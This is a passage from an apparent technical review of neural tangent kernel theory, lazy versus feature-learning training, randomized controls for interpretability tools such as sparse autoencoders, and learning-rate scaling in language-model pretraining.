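a sum with one term for each training example. The coefficient αᵢ is the error on example i added up over the whole of training, so examples that the network was slow to fit have large coefficients. One could explain why the network called a photograph a cat by listing the training photographs that contributed most. For networks that learn features, such attributions are usually approximations, because the kernel changes while the network trains.

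The list may not explain much. With a million training examples, the prediction could be the small remainder left after many large terms cancel. Each coefficient also depends on the rest of the dataset, since two copies of the same photograph would split the coefficient that one copy would have had. And the list shows which examples mattered, but not what about them mattered. That information is in the kernel, whose measure of similarity comes from the architecture and the initial weights.

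The kernel's *eigenfunctions* give a more compact description. An eigenvector v of the table K(X,X) assigns a number to every training input, and F(x) = Σᵢ v(xᵢ)K(xᵢ, x) extends this pattern to new inputs. After training for a time t, the network's output is

f(x) = Σₖ [(1 − e^(−λₖt)) / λₖ] (vₖ · y) Fₖ(x),

where λₖ is the eigenvalue of pattern k and vₖ · y measures how strongly the pattern is present in the labels y. At t = 10, the network has learned practically all of a pattern with eigenvalue 1, but only about 10% of one with eigenvalue 0.01.

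Some of these patterns are easy to understand. When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the kernel treats all directions alike, the patterns are polynomials, and the kernel usually favours those of low degree. A researcher could then say quite precisely what the network has learned, what it would learn next and why it fails on some inputs. But the labels determine only how much of each pattern the network uses, and shuffling them would leave the patterns unchanged. Such an account explains the function that the network computes, but it does not divide the computation into intermediate steps that training built.

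### A proposal for features that evolve in the lazy limit

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, dispute even this division between fixed features and a learned output. They propose treating the whole last hidden layer as the feature, and argue that it keeps changing no matter how wide the network is. To test this, they trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on part of the smaller Wikipedia text that Yang and Hu used for word vectors.

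| Movement of the last hidden layer | Width 10,000 | Width 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the whole layer's shift | 4.90 | 10.56 |
| Largest shift of a single neuron | 0.096 | 0.138 |

St-Arnaud and colleagues read the second row as agreeing with lazy theory, because the shifts are small, and the first as showing what the theory leaves out. But the trend with width fits the theory badly in both rows. When the width triples, the neurons in a lazy network should move about √3 times less, which would bring the largest shift down to roughly 0.055, and the whole layer's shift should stay about the same. Instead, both shifts grew. The networks may have been outside the lazy regime at these widths and training settings, in which case their movement is not evidence about the lazy limit.

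The paper also proves that the inner product of two inputs' activation vectors changes during training, even in the limit. This is compatible with Yang and Hu's result that the feature kernel stays fixed, because they divide the inner product by the width. By the calculation above, an inner product of around 10,000 changes by around 1. After the division, that change becomes 0.0001, and it vanishes as the network grows. Yang and Hu's version is more relevant to interpretability, because the effect of a change on a probe or a new output layer depends on how large the change is relative to the activations. The movement the proposal identifies is real, but it's the same small, aligned shift that Wentworth and the post's author had arrived at.

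The paper also objects to Yang and Hu's word-vector experiment because it used a linear network with one hidden layer, in which the vectors for different words began uncorrelated. With ReLUs and a second hidden layer, they begin with some correlation. However, each word enters the network as a list with a single 1, so any two different words are equally unlike each other. The formula that St-Arnaud and colleagues use gives every pair of words a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, after the first ReLU layer. "Queen" is therefore as close to "carrot" as to "king", and further layers keep all pairs equally correlated. Yang and Hu's general theorem also doesn't depend on the network being linear.

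### Reading features from the tangent kernel

In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Jennifer Lin treats the leading eigenvectors of the empirical NTK as candidate features and compares them with known features. This kernel is computed from the trained weights, so it can reflect changes made during training.

One test used a toy model of *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The model had 50 known features of unequal importance. The eigenvalues of its kernel dropped sharply at two places, one at the number of features the model could reconstruct and the other at the total number of features. The leading eigenvectors lined up with individual features only after Lin rescaled the kernel to account for each feature's importance, which nobody would know in a real model.

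The modular addition test trained a network of 512 squared-activation neurons to add numbers modulo 29, using 70% of the 841 possible pairs. After training, the kernel's leading eigenvalues formed two groups of 56. There are 14 distinct frequencies modulo 29, each with a sine and a cosine, so there are 28 waves in any one quantity. The first group's eigenvectors spanned the waves in the two input numbers, a and b, and the second group's eigenvectors spanned the waves in a + b and a − b. On a scale where 28 is perfect, the first group's overlap with the waves in a was 27.54 and the second group's overlap with the waves in a + b was 26.53, compared with about 1.8 for random vectors.

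The first group was already present at initialization. The part of the kernel that comes from the first-layer weights contains the factor x · x′, which is zero unless the input pairs x and x′ share their first or second number. At initialization, the remaining factor is roughly the same for all pairs that share one number. Shifting all the numbers by the same amount, wrapping around at the end, therefore hardly changes the kernel, and waves are the natural eigenvectors of a kernel with that symmetry.

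Lin's suggestion that one could perhaps have predicted the network's use of Fourier features from this initial kernel seems too strong. The 28 waves in a can be added to make any function of a that averages to zero, so the first group contains every such function and does not single out waves. The kernel is as symmetric under scrambling the numbers as it is under shifting them. It also does not single out functions of a + b, which the task requires. A lazy version of this network would have a simple spectrum that we could explain, but it would still fail on new pairs.

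The second group shows learning. Its overlap with the waves in a + b was small at the start and rose smoothly, fastest around the onset of grokking, between epochs 75 and 100. By the end, the kernel treated pairs with the same sum as related. Since all 14 frequencies are included, this too is evidence that the network had learned that a + b matters, but not evidence that it represents the sum by waves in particular.

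The result for a one-layer transformer is more specific. On this task, such a transformer uses only a few frequencies, which vary from run to run and were 1 and 12 in the run that Lin describes in detail. Lin computed a separate kernel for each weight matrix because the layers' contributions differed by orders of magnitude. For the attention output and both MLP matrices, the kernels' leading eigenvectors matched waves in a and b separately at those two frequencies, with overlaps of 3.86 to 3.90 out of 4. For the final unembedding matrix, which converts activations to output scores, they matched waves in a + b, with an overlap of 3.97. Random vectors scored between 0.10 and 0.16. The kernels therefore show which frequencies the network uses and give some idea of where it combines them. For the unembedding matrix, however, the kernel is just the inner product of the last activations, so PCA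 without centring would find the same waves.

Lin also applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google, using 1,024 passages from TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic stories. Lin tested whether any of the top 25 eigenvectors at each layer could predict a grammatical property of the model's next word. The score is the chance that a passage with the property ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The best kernel direction beat the best PCA direction on 13 of 14 properties, usually by a small margin. The kernel direction scored 0.994 for nouns and 0.80 for plurals, compared with 0.964 and 0.72 for PCA. The exception was the third person, where the kernel direction scored 0.84 and PCA scored 0.86.

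Lin acknowledges that these are correlations, and nobody has yet shown that changing a model along one of these directions changes its behaviour in the expected way. Separating what training added from what the architecture and the text supply would take a randomized control, and beating PCA is not a substitute for one. This is also not quite the experiment Wentworth asked for, because the networks were not lazy. The closest to it is the modular addition test, where the kernel at initialization held only structure that came from the architecture and the encoding.

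### Useful computation through an untrained interior

A network can also do something intelligible when its hidden weights stay at their random initial values. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze a transformer's randomly initialized attention and MLP layers. They trained only the embeddings, which turn words and their positions into vectors, and the unembedding. The table gives the median test accuracy over ten runs of two-layer transformers. For the last column, they trained only the unembedding.

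| Task | Embeddings and unembedding, width 1,024 | Same, width 16 | All weights, width 1,024 | Unembedding only, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Recalling the value paired with a marker | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 17.7% |
| Adding 10-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Checking balanced parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Training only the unembedding amounts to using fixed random features, and on modular addition it did no better than guessing. Training the embeddings as well gave perfect accuracy. The trained embeddings for modular addition formed circles, as they do in fully trained transformers. On the recall task, the frozen attention heads produced a pattern like that of an induction circuit.

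Zhong and Andreas conclude that random transformers already contain these algorithms, and that training the embeddings finds inputs that bring them out. They call this *subspace selection*. In the modular addition model, ten directions accounted for 73% of the variance in the embeddings and 45% after the second layer, while the ten most variable neurons accounted for about 3%. The computation therefore used a small subspace spread across many neurons.

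Whether the algorithm was "already there" is partly a matter of definition. A similar question came up in the comments on *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*. One commenter mentioned that people can make a random network perform well by pruning it (deleting some of its connections), without training the remaining weights. The post's author replied that the number of possible prunings grows exponentially with network size, so choosing a good one is itself a form of optimization. Choosing vectors for 199 numbers in a 1,024-dimensional space is a form of optimization for the same reason. Training produced the circles, and the random layers supplied enough varied nonlinear functions to use them.

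These transformers are not lazy in the sense of the theorems. Their hidden weights stay fixed, but the hidden activations on a given input change a great deal because the embeddings that feed them change. In the lazy limit the embeddings would hardly move either, so the models could not learn this way. The experiment undermines the first premise, that a mechanistic explanation describes only structure that training produced, because an account of how one of these models adds numbers would have to include both the learned circles and the random weights that process them.

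Freezing a transformer's interior limits what it can learn. Zhong and Andreas trained narrow transformers of width 128 to memorise a table of random associations. The fully trained model learned 80% of them and stored 2.9 bits per trainable parameter, while the model with a frozen interior learned under 5% and stored 0.4 bits. When frozen models were trained to imitate another transformer, their error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 and then to 32. On TinyStories, a frozen model of width 512 produced largely grammatical but rambling text. Its loss was 2.64, about the same as that of a fully trained model of width 32, while the best fully trained models reached 1.35. Using four frozen layers instead of two slightly increased the loss.

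Training the hidden layers thus helps a good deal, even on simple stories. But a researcher who found the induction-like pattern in one of the frozen transformers could easily think that training the attention weights had produced it. Zhong and Andreas warn that inspecting weight matrices without considering how a model behaves on natural data may reveal little about what the model has learned. They suggest trying sparse autoencoders and automated neuron labelling on networks with random hidden layers.

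## What interpretability tools find in untrained networks

Zhong and Andreas suggested a randomized control, in which researchers run the same tool on an untrained network and see how much of the original result comes back. The untrained network has the same architecture and receives the same data but has no learned structure, so any result comes from the data, the architecture or the tool. The control also matters for lazy training because a very wide, lazily trained network has almost the same hidden activations as it had at initialization. A measure that gives trained and untrained networks the same score therefore could not show whether a model was trained in the lazy or the feature-learning regime.

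Such controls are older than SAEs. Many researchers used to explain image classifiers with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly drove a decision. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks on these maps. One replaces the classifier's weights with random values, and the other trains the classifier on shuffled labels. A map that explains what the classifier learned should change in both cases. Two well-known methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the first check, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). A method can also pass both checks and still be uninformative.

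### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the weight check to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers also published the weights from before the first training step. They compared five versions of each model, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

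| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Random, as before training | Random, as before training |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Random, matched to the trained mean and variance | Random, matched in the same way |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random, matched in the same way |
| Noise control | New random vector each time a token appears | Trained |

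The noise control keeps the trained weights but replaces the input with noise. A word gets a different vector each time it appears, so no direction can consistently represent it.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at various layers, using 100 million tokens of text. Each dictionary had 64 times as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions, and the SAE could use 32 of them per token. They sampled 100 directions from each SAE and had the language model Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each from passages that activated it. In a test called fuzzing, they then gave the same model passages with some tokens marked and had it judge from the explanation whether the marked tokens had activated the direction. The score is the chance that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

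In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of the trained and randomized models about equally well. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed in larger models. Changing the dictionary size or training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens did not change the pattern.

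The two re-randomized versions resembled the trained model more than the step-0 version did. Heap and colleagues suspect that this is because re-randomizing preserves the overall size of the trained weights, which may affect how activations grow from layer to layer. Because those sizes come from training, the re-randomized models still carry some of its effects. The step-0 model is therefore the cleaner comparison for testing whether training built any structure.

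### Features that respond to a single token

Heap and colleagues expected the features of trained models to be more abstract than those of untrained models, so they measured how many different tokens activate each feature. Let π(v) be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token v in its most activating passages. The entropy, H = −Σ π(v) ln π(v), is 0 for a feature that responds to one token and about 2.1 for one that responds equally to eight.

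In the trained models, entropy rose through the layers, so later features activated on a wider range of tokens. In the randomized models, entropy was generally lower, and features did not become more complex in later layers. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction, since it was also high throughout the noise control, where the features were meaningless. But high entropy combined with a good explanation score suggests that a feature responds to something the tokens have in common.

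Single-token features could explain much of the similarity in scores. If a feature responds only to the word "span", a language model can easily write and check an explanation of it. An SAE researcher made this point in a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, and added that all three sample features shown for the random model were single-token features. Explanations of such features can be correct, because a random transformer carries a consistent trace of each token through its layers and an SAE can find it. Correct explanations are therefore not evidence that training produced the features.

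Dictionary size may also help explain why the gap narrowed in larger models. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The smallest model's SAE has 32,768 directions, too few to give each token its own, while the largest model's SAE has 262,144. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that features become more specific as SAEs grow.

Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random models. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer with random weights, and explanation scores clearly distinguished the random transformer from the trained one. Many of the random model's features responded to a single token. The researchers could not interpret others, which responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from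 trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones.

Heap and colleagues attribute the chess result to the data. A rare word such as "serendipitous" is a sparse signal with its own meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. The chess study also used a harder test, comparing features with known facts about the board rather than checking whether a language model could describe them.

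Some SAE researchers accepted the results but attributed them to problems with evaluation methods. A comment credited to Leo Gao in the same forum discussion makes this argument and predicts that features from random networks would be "qualitatively much worse". This is close to the position of Heap and colleagues, who claim only that a high average score does not show that an SAE has found what a trained model learned, not that SAEs fail to find it.

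### Why random networks look sparse

An SAE can do well only if a few directions at a time can account for the activations. Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses about why this is true of random networks. The first is that the input already has such structure and the network preserves it. Suppose an input x has the form that an SAE assumes,

x = Dz + noise,

with directions D and a sparse list z. After multiplication by any weight matrix W,

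Wx = (WD)z + W × noise.

The directions have changed but the sparse list z has not, so one could still use an SAE to look for it. The argument holds exactly for a single matrix but is only suggestive for networks with nonlinearities.

The second hypothesis is that random networks add sparse structure of their own. To test it, Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through an untrained two-layer network and trained SAEs on the inputs and the outputs. Inputs built from sparse features were much easier to describe with a few directions than Gaussian noise was, but the difference was small for the outputs. This suggests that random networks make their outputs fairly sparse whatever the input. Word vectors and Pythia's token embeddings also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network.

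They found some support for both hypotheses and left open which matters more. The noise control suggests that at least the explanations are due to the data. Scores fell to chance when tokens no longer had consistent vectors, so sparse activations alone are not enough to produce features that a language model can describe.

### SAEs with random parts

A randomized network tests whether a result depends on what the network learned. To test whether it depends on what the SAE learned, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomized parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the feature's direction. They trained three restricted versions:

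- With a *frozen decoder*, the directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- With a *frozen encoder*, the patterns that activate each feature are random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at or above 0.8.

Most of the experiments used layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features per SAE. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best feature predicts a property of a text, such as its language or the profession it describes, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing test replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan without changing other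 facts about Paris. The table gives results for BatchTopK, a common type of SAE, averaged over three runs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). Each baseline figure is the best score any baseline achieved on that measure. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen decoder, so no single baseline achieved both.

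"Match" also slightly overstates the similarity. In 30 comparisons covering two models and two types of SAE, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 on probing, 20 on editing and all 30 on explained variance. Still, the differences in probing and editing were often small, considering how much the other SAEs' ability to learn had been restricted.

The interpretability result depends on which part of the SAE is frozen. A soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88, but its encoder was trained, and the encoder determines which passages activate a feature. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing scores 0.5. A random direction can therefore have a sensible explanation if the SAE has learned when to activate it, but random activation patterns are much harder to explain.

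Part of the problem is that the tests leave a trained SAE little room to improve on simpler baselines. *SAEBench* (2025), the benchmark suite behind the probing and editing tests, reports an accuracy of 0.65 for probes that read the residual stream's coordinates at this layer directly, without an SAE. If the settings are comparable, a fully trained SAE raises that accuracy by only about 0.07, and an SAE with a frozen decoder achieves more than half of that gain. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will predict a given property by chance.

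The editing test also selects from these features, using a trained mask to choose which values to swap. In one of the configurations tried on Llama-3-8B, SAEs with a frozen decoder averaged zero explained variance and chance-level probing accuracy over three runs, but still averaged 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAEs.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the same suite and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its other measures at their usual settings. The remaining measures varied more between reruns and distinguished between SAEs less well than the field had assumed.

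The experiments undermine the inference that an SAE with a good score has found the individual directions the model uses. They don't suggest that the models lack learned features, because all these SAEs were applied to activations from trained language models. A random direction can predict a text's topic only if the activations contain information about the topic.

### Do SAEs train lazily?

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that SAEs themselves train lazily, reaching a low reconstruction error through small adjustments to random starting directions. They saw signs of this in a JumpReLU SAE. After 5% of training, its explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its directions had hardly turned. At 10% of training, the cosine similarities between the directions and their starting values were still concentrated near 0.8.

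The soft-frozen decoder tests this idea by enforcing the limit throughout training. If SAEs must learn new directions to score well, the restricted version should do much worse. Korznikov and colleagues consider its performance strong support for lazy training. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered explained variance from 0.785 to 0.691, while the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

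They also argue that a soft-frozen direction has essentially no chance of ending up exactly on a given feature of the model. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the chance that any of the 73,728 random starting directions has a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more to that feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵.

A direction in the soft-frozen SAE can get much closer to a real feature than a random direction would. If it keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value, it can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting value, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE can thus learn to point partly toward real features, so its good results do not show that random directions are enough. The fully frozen decoder tests this better, and it did considerably worse on reconstruction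 and editing.

This is also a looser meaning of "lazy" than the one in the theory of wide networks, where the relative change in the weights shrinks toward zero in the lazy limit. At a similarity of 0.8, a direction has turned by 37 degrees and moved by 63% of its length. Korznikov and colleagues do not compare the SAE with its linear approximation in the weights, which would test directly whether training was lazy. The unrestricted JumpReLU SAE also reached 0.80 explained variance within the first 5% of training, slightly more than the soft-frozen version reached by the end (0.79), so the minority of directions that turned further may have improved the reconstruction.

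Repeated training runs suggest that many SAE directions do move far from where they start. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, changing only the random initialization. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in almost none. For JumpReLU SAEs, the stable share was around 60%.

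A similarity of 0.7 almost certainly means that at least one of the two directions moved beyond the soft-frozen limit. If both started at random and moved as far as the limit allows toward the same feature, their similarity would be about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or perhaps 0.5 if both started out pointing partly toward it.

Both studies may be right about their own SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues used a dictionary 4.5 times as large and half as much training data, so each direction probably received fewer updates. They also measured the similarities early in training, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features grows as training continues. The lazy account may describe early training or rarely active features better than it describes a well-trained SAE as a whole.

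### Recovering features that are known to exist

The true features of a language model are unknown, so an SAE can't be checked against them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with the correct number of features and sparsity. They counted a direction as recovered if some SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it.

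When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 directions (BatchTopK found 3). The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some directions were far more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

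This test is demanding because two random directions in 100 dimensions overlap by about 0.1, so the 19 other active directions add noise of about 0.4 to a signal of 1. TopK still succeeded when the directions were equally common, which shows that the problem can be solved and that explained variance is a poor indicator of whether an SAE has solved it. But TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

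Trained SAEs can still learn something about the true directions in such tests. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes a different artificial problem, in which a separate algorithm refines a dictionary over repeated rounds. When the algorithm started from a trained TopK decoder, its score for matching the true features rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds. When it started from a random dictionary, the score began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level.

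### The dead-salmon test

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem and proposes turning the randomized control into a formal hypothesis test.

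The researcher first chooses a number T that measures how good an explanation is, such as the accuracy of a probe. They then apply the whole method to the trained network and to B randomized networks. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomized networks with T at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1).

Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech with 85% accuracy in a trained model, and the researcher also trains probes on 20 randomized copies. If none of these reaches 85%, p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If one does, p = 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. Adding 1 to both the number of copies that reach 85% and the total number of copies ensures that a network with nothing to find passes the 0.05 threshold at most 5% of the time.

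The paper applies the test to BERT, an early language model from Google. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomized copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers. A review's individual words reveal a good deal about whether it is positive, and that information survives a pass through random layers. The test measures how much the trained layers add, so these results do not show that BERT failed to learn about sentiment or grammar.

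Another experiment kept the trained embeddings of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and randomized the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings of place names explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end of the model. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and in the last few layers the difference was about 25 times the spread among the randomized models. The improvement was still modest, so a very clear statistical result need not mean that the layers had learned much.

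What interpretability tools find in an untrained network depends on which parts the researcher randomizes. Randomizing everything except the trained embeddings tests whether the later layers add anything to them, and randomizing the whole network tests whether training contributed at all. Researchers can also re-randomize one block, rotate the activations at random or use a partly trained model.

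The test is easiest to apply to a single claim. Testing 10,000 SAE features separately, with the simplest correction for multiple tests, would require a p-value of 0.000005 or less for each feature, and getting one that low would take about 200,000 randomized networks. Even an explanation that passes may not be the only one that does, because several incompatible explanations of a network can fit the same evidence equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the deeper problem.

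### Measures that do tell trained networks from random ones

Some measures distinguish trained networks from untrained ones where explanation scores do not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, a much smaller share of features recurred across runs than with the trained GPT-2, though many still received high explanation scores. Recurrence does not prove that a model uses a feature, but in the trained GPT-2, removing features that recurred harmed next-word predictions far more than removing those that did not.

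*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), by several of Heap's collaborators, measures computation instead of activations. It trains SAEs on both the input and the output of an MLP layer and calculates how strongly each output feature depends on each input feature. Each output feature depended on far fewer input features in trained language models than in random ones. This measurement is closer to what a circuit requires because it shows how features affect one another.

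Searching a model's raw coordinates for meaningful features, without an SAE, also gave very different results for trained and random weights. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports average detection scores of 0.76 to 0.84 for trained models from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families and 0.60 to 0.68 for random versions. Of the 175 listed features, the method found none in the random Qwen and Gemma models and 11 in the random Mistral. The paper attributes the remaining signal to similarities between token embeddings, which persist through random layers.

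Researchers have also begun to run controls on the SAE itself. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) compares SAE features with random directions in a transformer trained on patients' disease histories. The random directions did better on some measures of how specific a feature is to a medical context, but left 67% of the variance in the activations unexplained, compared with 0.2% for the SAE.

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect a consistent trace of fine-tuning inside a model, but a random dictionary, used as a control, detected it equally well. The paper kept the finding that fine-tuning leaves this trace and dropped the claim that the finding was evidence about SAE features.

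## Which regime language-model pretraining occupies

The theory of wide networks seems to place language models in the lazy regime. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) reports that most developers of large models use the standard parameterization and tune a single learning rate at each model size. Yang and Hu showed that stable training under this parameterization requires a learning rate that shrinks as 1/n, where n is the network's width, and that this gives kernel behaviour at infinite width. Sohl-Dickstein, Novak and colleagues had already complained in *On the Infinite Width Limit of Neural Networks with a Standard Parameterization* (2020) that the learning rates in infinite-width theory did not closely match the ones people typically used.

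### The learning-rate puzzle

Suppose a developer widens a network from 256 neurons per layer to 4,096. By the theory, the largest stable learning rate should fall to a sixteenth. Haas and colleagues found that the best learning rate often falls only about fourfold, in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the width. Training at that rate works and the networks learn features, even though the theory implies that it should be unstable. The learning rates that OpenAI reported for its GPT-3 models fall similarly, roughly as n^(−0.65), although the models also differ in depth, batch size and number of attention heads.

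Haas and colleagues first tested two other explanations. The theory assumes that changes in the weights line up with the activations they act on. If they lined up less well in wider networks, larger learning rates would be safe. In transformers, this alignment did weaken during training, but it hardly depended on width even after about 2,000 batches. The second explanation was that training becomes unstable in the first few steps and then recovers. In a two-layer linear network where this can happen, the largest stable learning rate still fell as 1/n.

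### Training while the logits grow

They attribute this to the loss function. A language model's raw outputs are its *logits*, one score for each token that could come next. With squared loss, the error signal is the output minus the target, so an output that overshoots makes the next update larger. Cross-entropy first turns the logits into probabilities, and its error signal is the probability minus the target, which stays between −1 and 1 however large the logits become.

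In a network whose last hidden layer has n = 10,000 neurons, each with an activation of about 1, one gradient step on the output weights changes an output by about 10,000 times the learning rate times the error signal. If the error signal is initially 1, a learning rate of 1/n (0.0001) moves the output by about 1, and a learning rate of 1/√n (0.01) moves it by about 100. At the larger rate with squared loss, the error signal is then about 100, so the next step moves the output by about 10,000, and training diverges. With cross-entropy, the error signal is still at most 1, so the next step moves the logit by at most about 100. The larger rate also moves the neurons in the second hidden layer by about 1, compared with 0.01 at the smaller rate.

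Haas and colleagues prove a general version for fully connected networks with at least two hidden layers, trained by plain gradient descent for a fixed number of steps. When the learning rate shrinks as n^(−α), there are three ranges under cross-entropy:

| Learning rate | Logits | Change in hidden layers after the first | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| α ≥ 1 | Bounded | Vanishes, as 1/√n or faster | Stable |
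| ½ ≤ α < 1 | Grow as n^(1−α) | Scales as n^(½−α), so constant at α = ½ | Stable |
| α < ½ | Blow up | Blows up | Unstable |

Haas and colleagues call the middle range *controlled divergence*. It does not exist with squared loss, because training is then unstable whenever α is below 1. At α = ½, every hidden layer after the first learns features at any width, but the change in the first layer shrinks as 1/n. In the infinite-width limit, the predicted probabilities for a training example approach 0 or 1 after a single step, so the network memorises that example. Haas and colleagues suggest that growing logits may help explain why neural networks are often overconfident.

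They tested the theory on image classifiers with widths up to 16,384. The largest stable learning rate fell as 1/n with squared loss and, in the deeper networks, as 1/√n with cross-entropy. Applying squared loss to probabilities instead of logits did not help, because its gradients then vanish when the logits are far apart. Cross-entropy outperformed squared loss by a wider margin in the standard parameterization than in µP. This fits their account, because µP lets every layer learn with either loss.

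The predicted exponents were sometimes wrong at practical widths. In one experiment that used the same learning rate at every width, the first layer learned more slowly in wider networks, contrary to the theory. Haas and colleagues attribute this to the initial output weights, which still had a larger effect than the updates to them. They estimate that the predicted behaviour would become dominant at a width of about 40 million.

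### GPT-style models trained with Adam

Haas and colleagues also trained GPT-style transformers with six blocks and widths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 (30 million to 1.4 billion parameters). With plain gradient descent, both the best and the largest stable learning rates fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the width, as the theory of controlled divergence predicts.

Developers use Adam, however, which requires a different explanation. Yang and Littwin had remarked that hidden layers trained with Adam can already learn features at a learning rate proportional to 1/n. Haas and colleagues checked this by measuring how much each layer's own weight changes contributed to its output. At that rate, the contribution was about the same at every width in the hidden and output layers, but shrank as 1/n in the embeddings and in the trainable scale factors of the normalization layers.

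These scale factors seem to explain why the best learning rate for the transformers fell more slowly than 1/n. When Haas and colleagues froze the scale factors at their initial values, the best rate fell at closer to 1/n. A developer who uses a single learning rate has to compromise between hidden layers, which need a smaller rate as the model widens, and embeddings and scale factors, which do not. A wide model's hidden layers could therefore learn a great deal while its embeddings learn less.

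The logits did not diverge in these transformers either. Outputs grow as √n only when the width n is much larger than the number of outputs, so training did not have to tolerate such growth, although Yang and Littwin's remark had seemed to imply that it would. By a standard estimate for random matrices, a shift of order 1 in the last hidden layer changes the typical logit by at most about 1 + √(n/V) through the initial output weights, where V is the vocabulary size. With 50,000 tokens, this bound is about 1.3 at width 4,096 and 1.5 at 12,288, the width of the largest GPT-3 model, so the growth would hardly be noticeable at these sizes.

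Controlled divergence explains the puzzle for plain gradient descent, but in language models much of the explanation lies in Adam and the large vocabulary. The evidence for Adam is also more limited. Haas and colleagues had the resources for only one run per setting, and they trained each model on about 1.4 billion tokens. That is one token per parameter for the largest model, compared with 20 in Dey and colleagues' scaling experiments.

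### Networks in which feature learning faded

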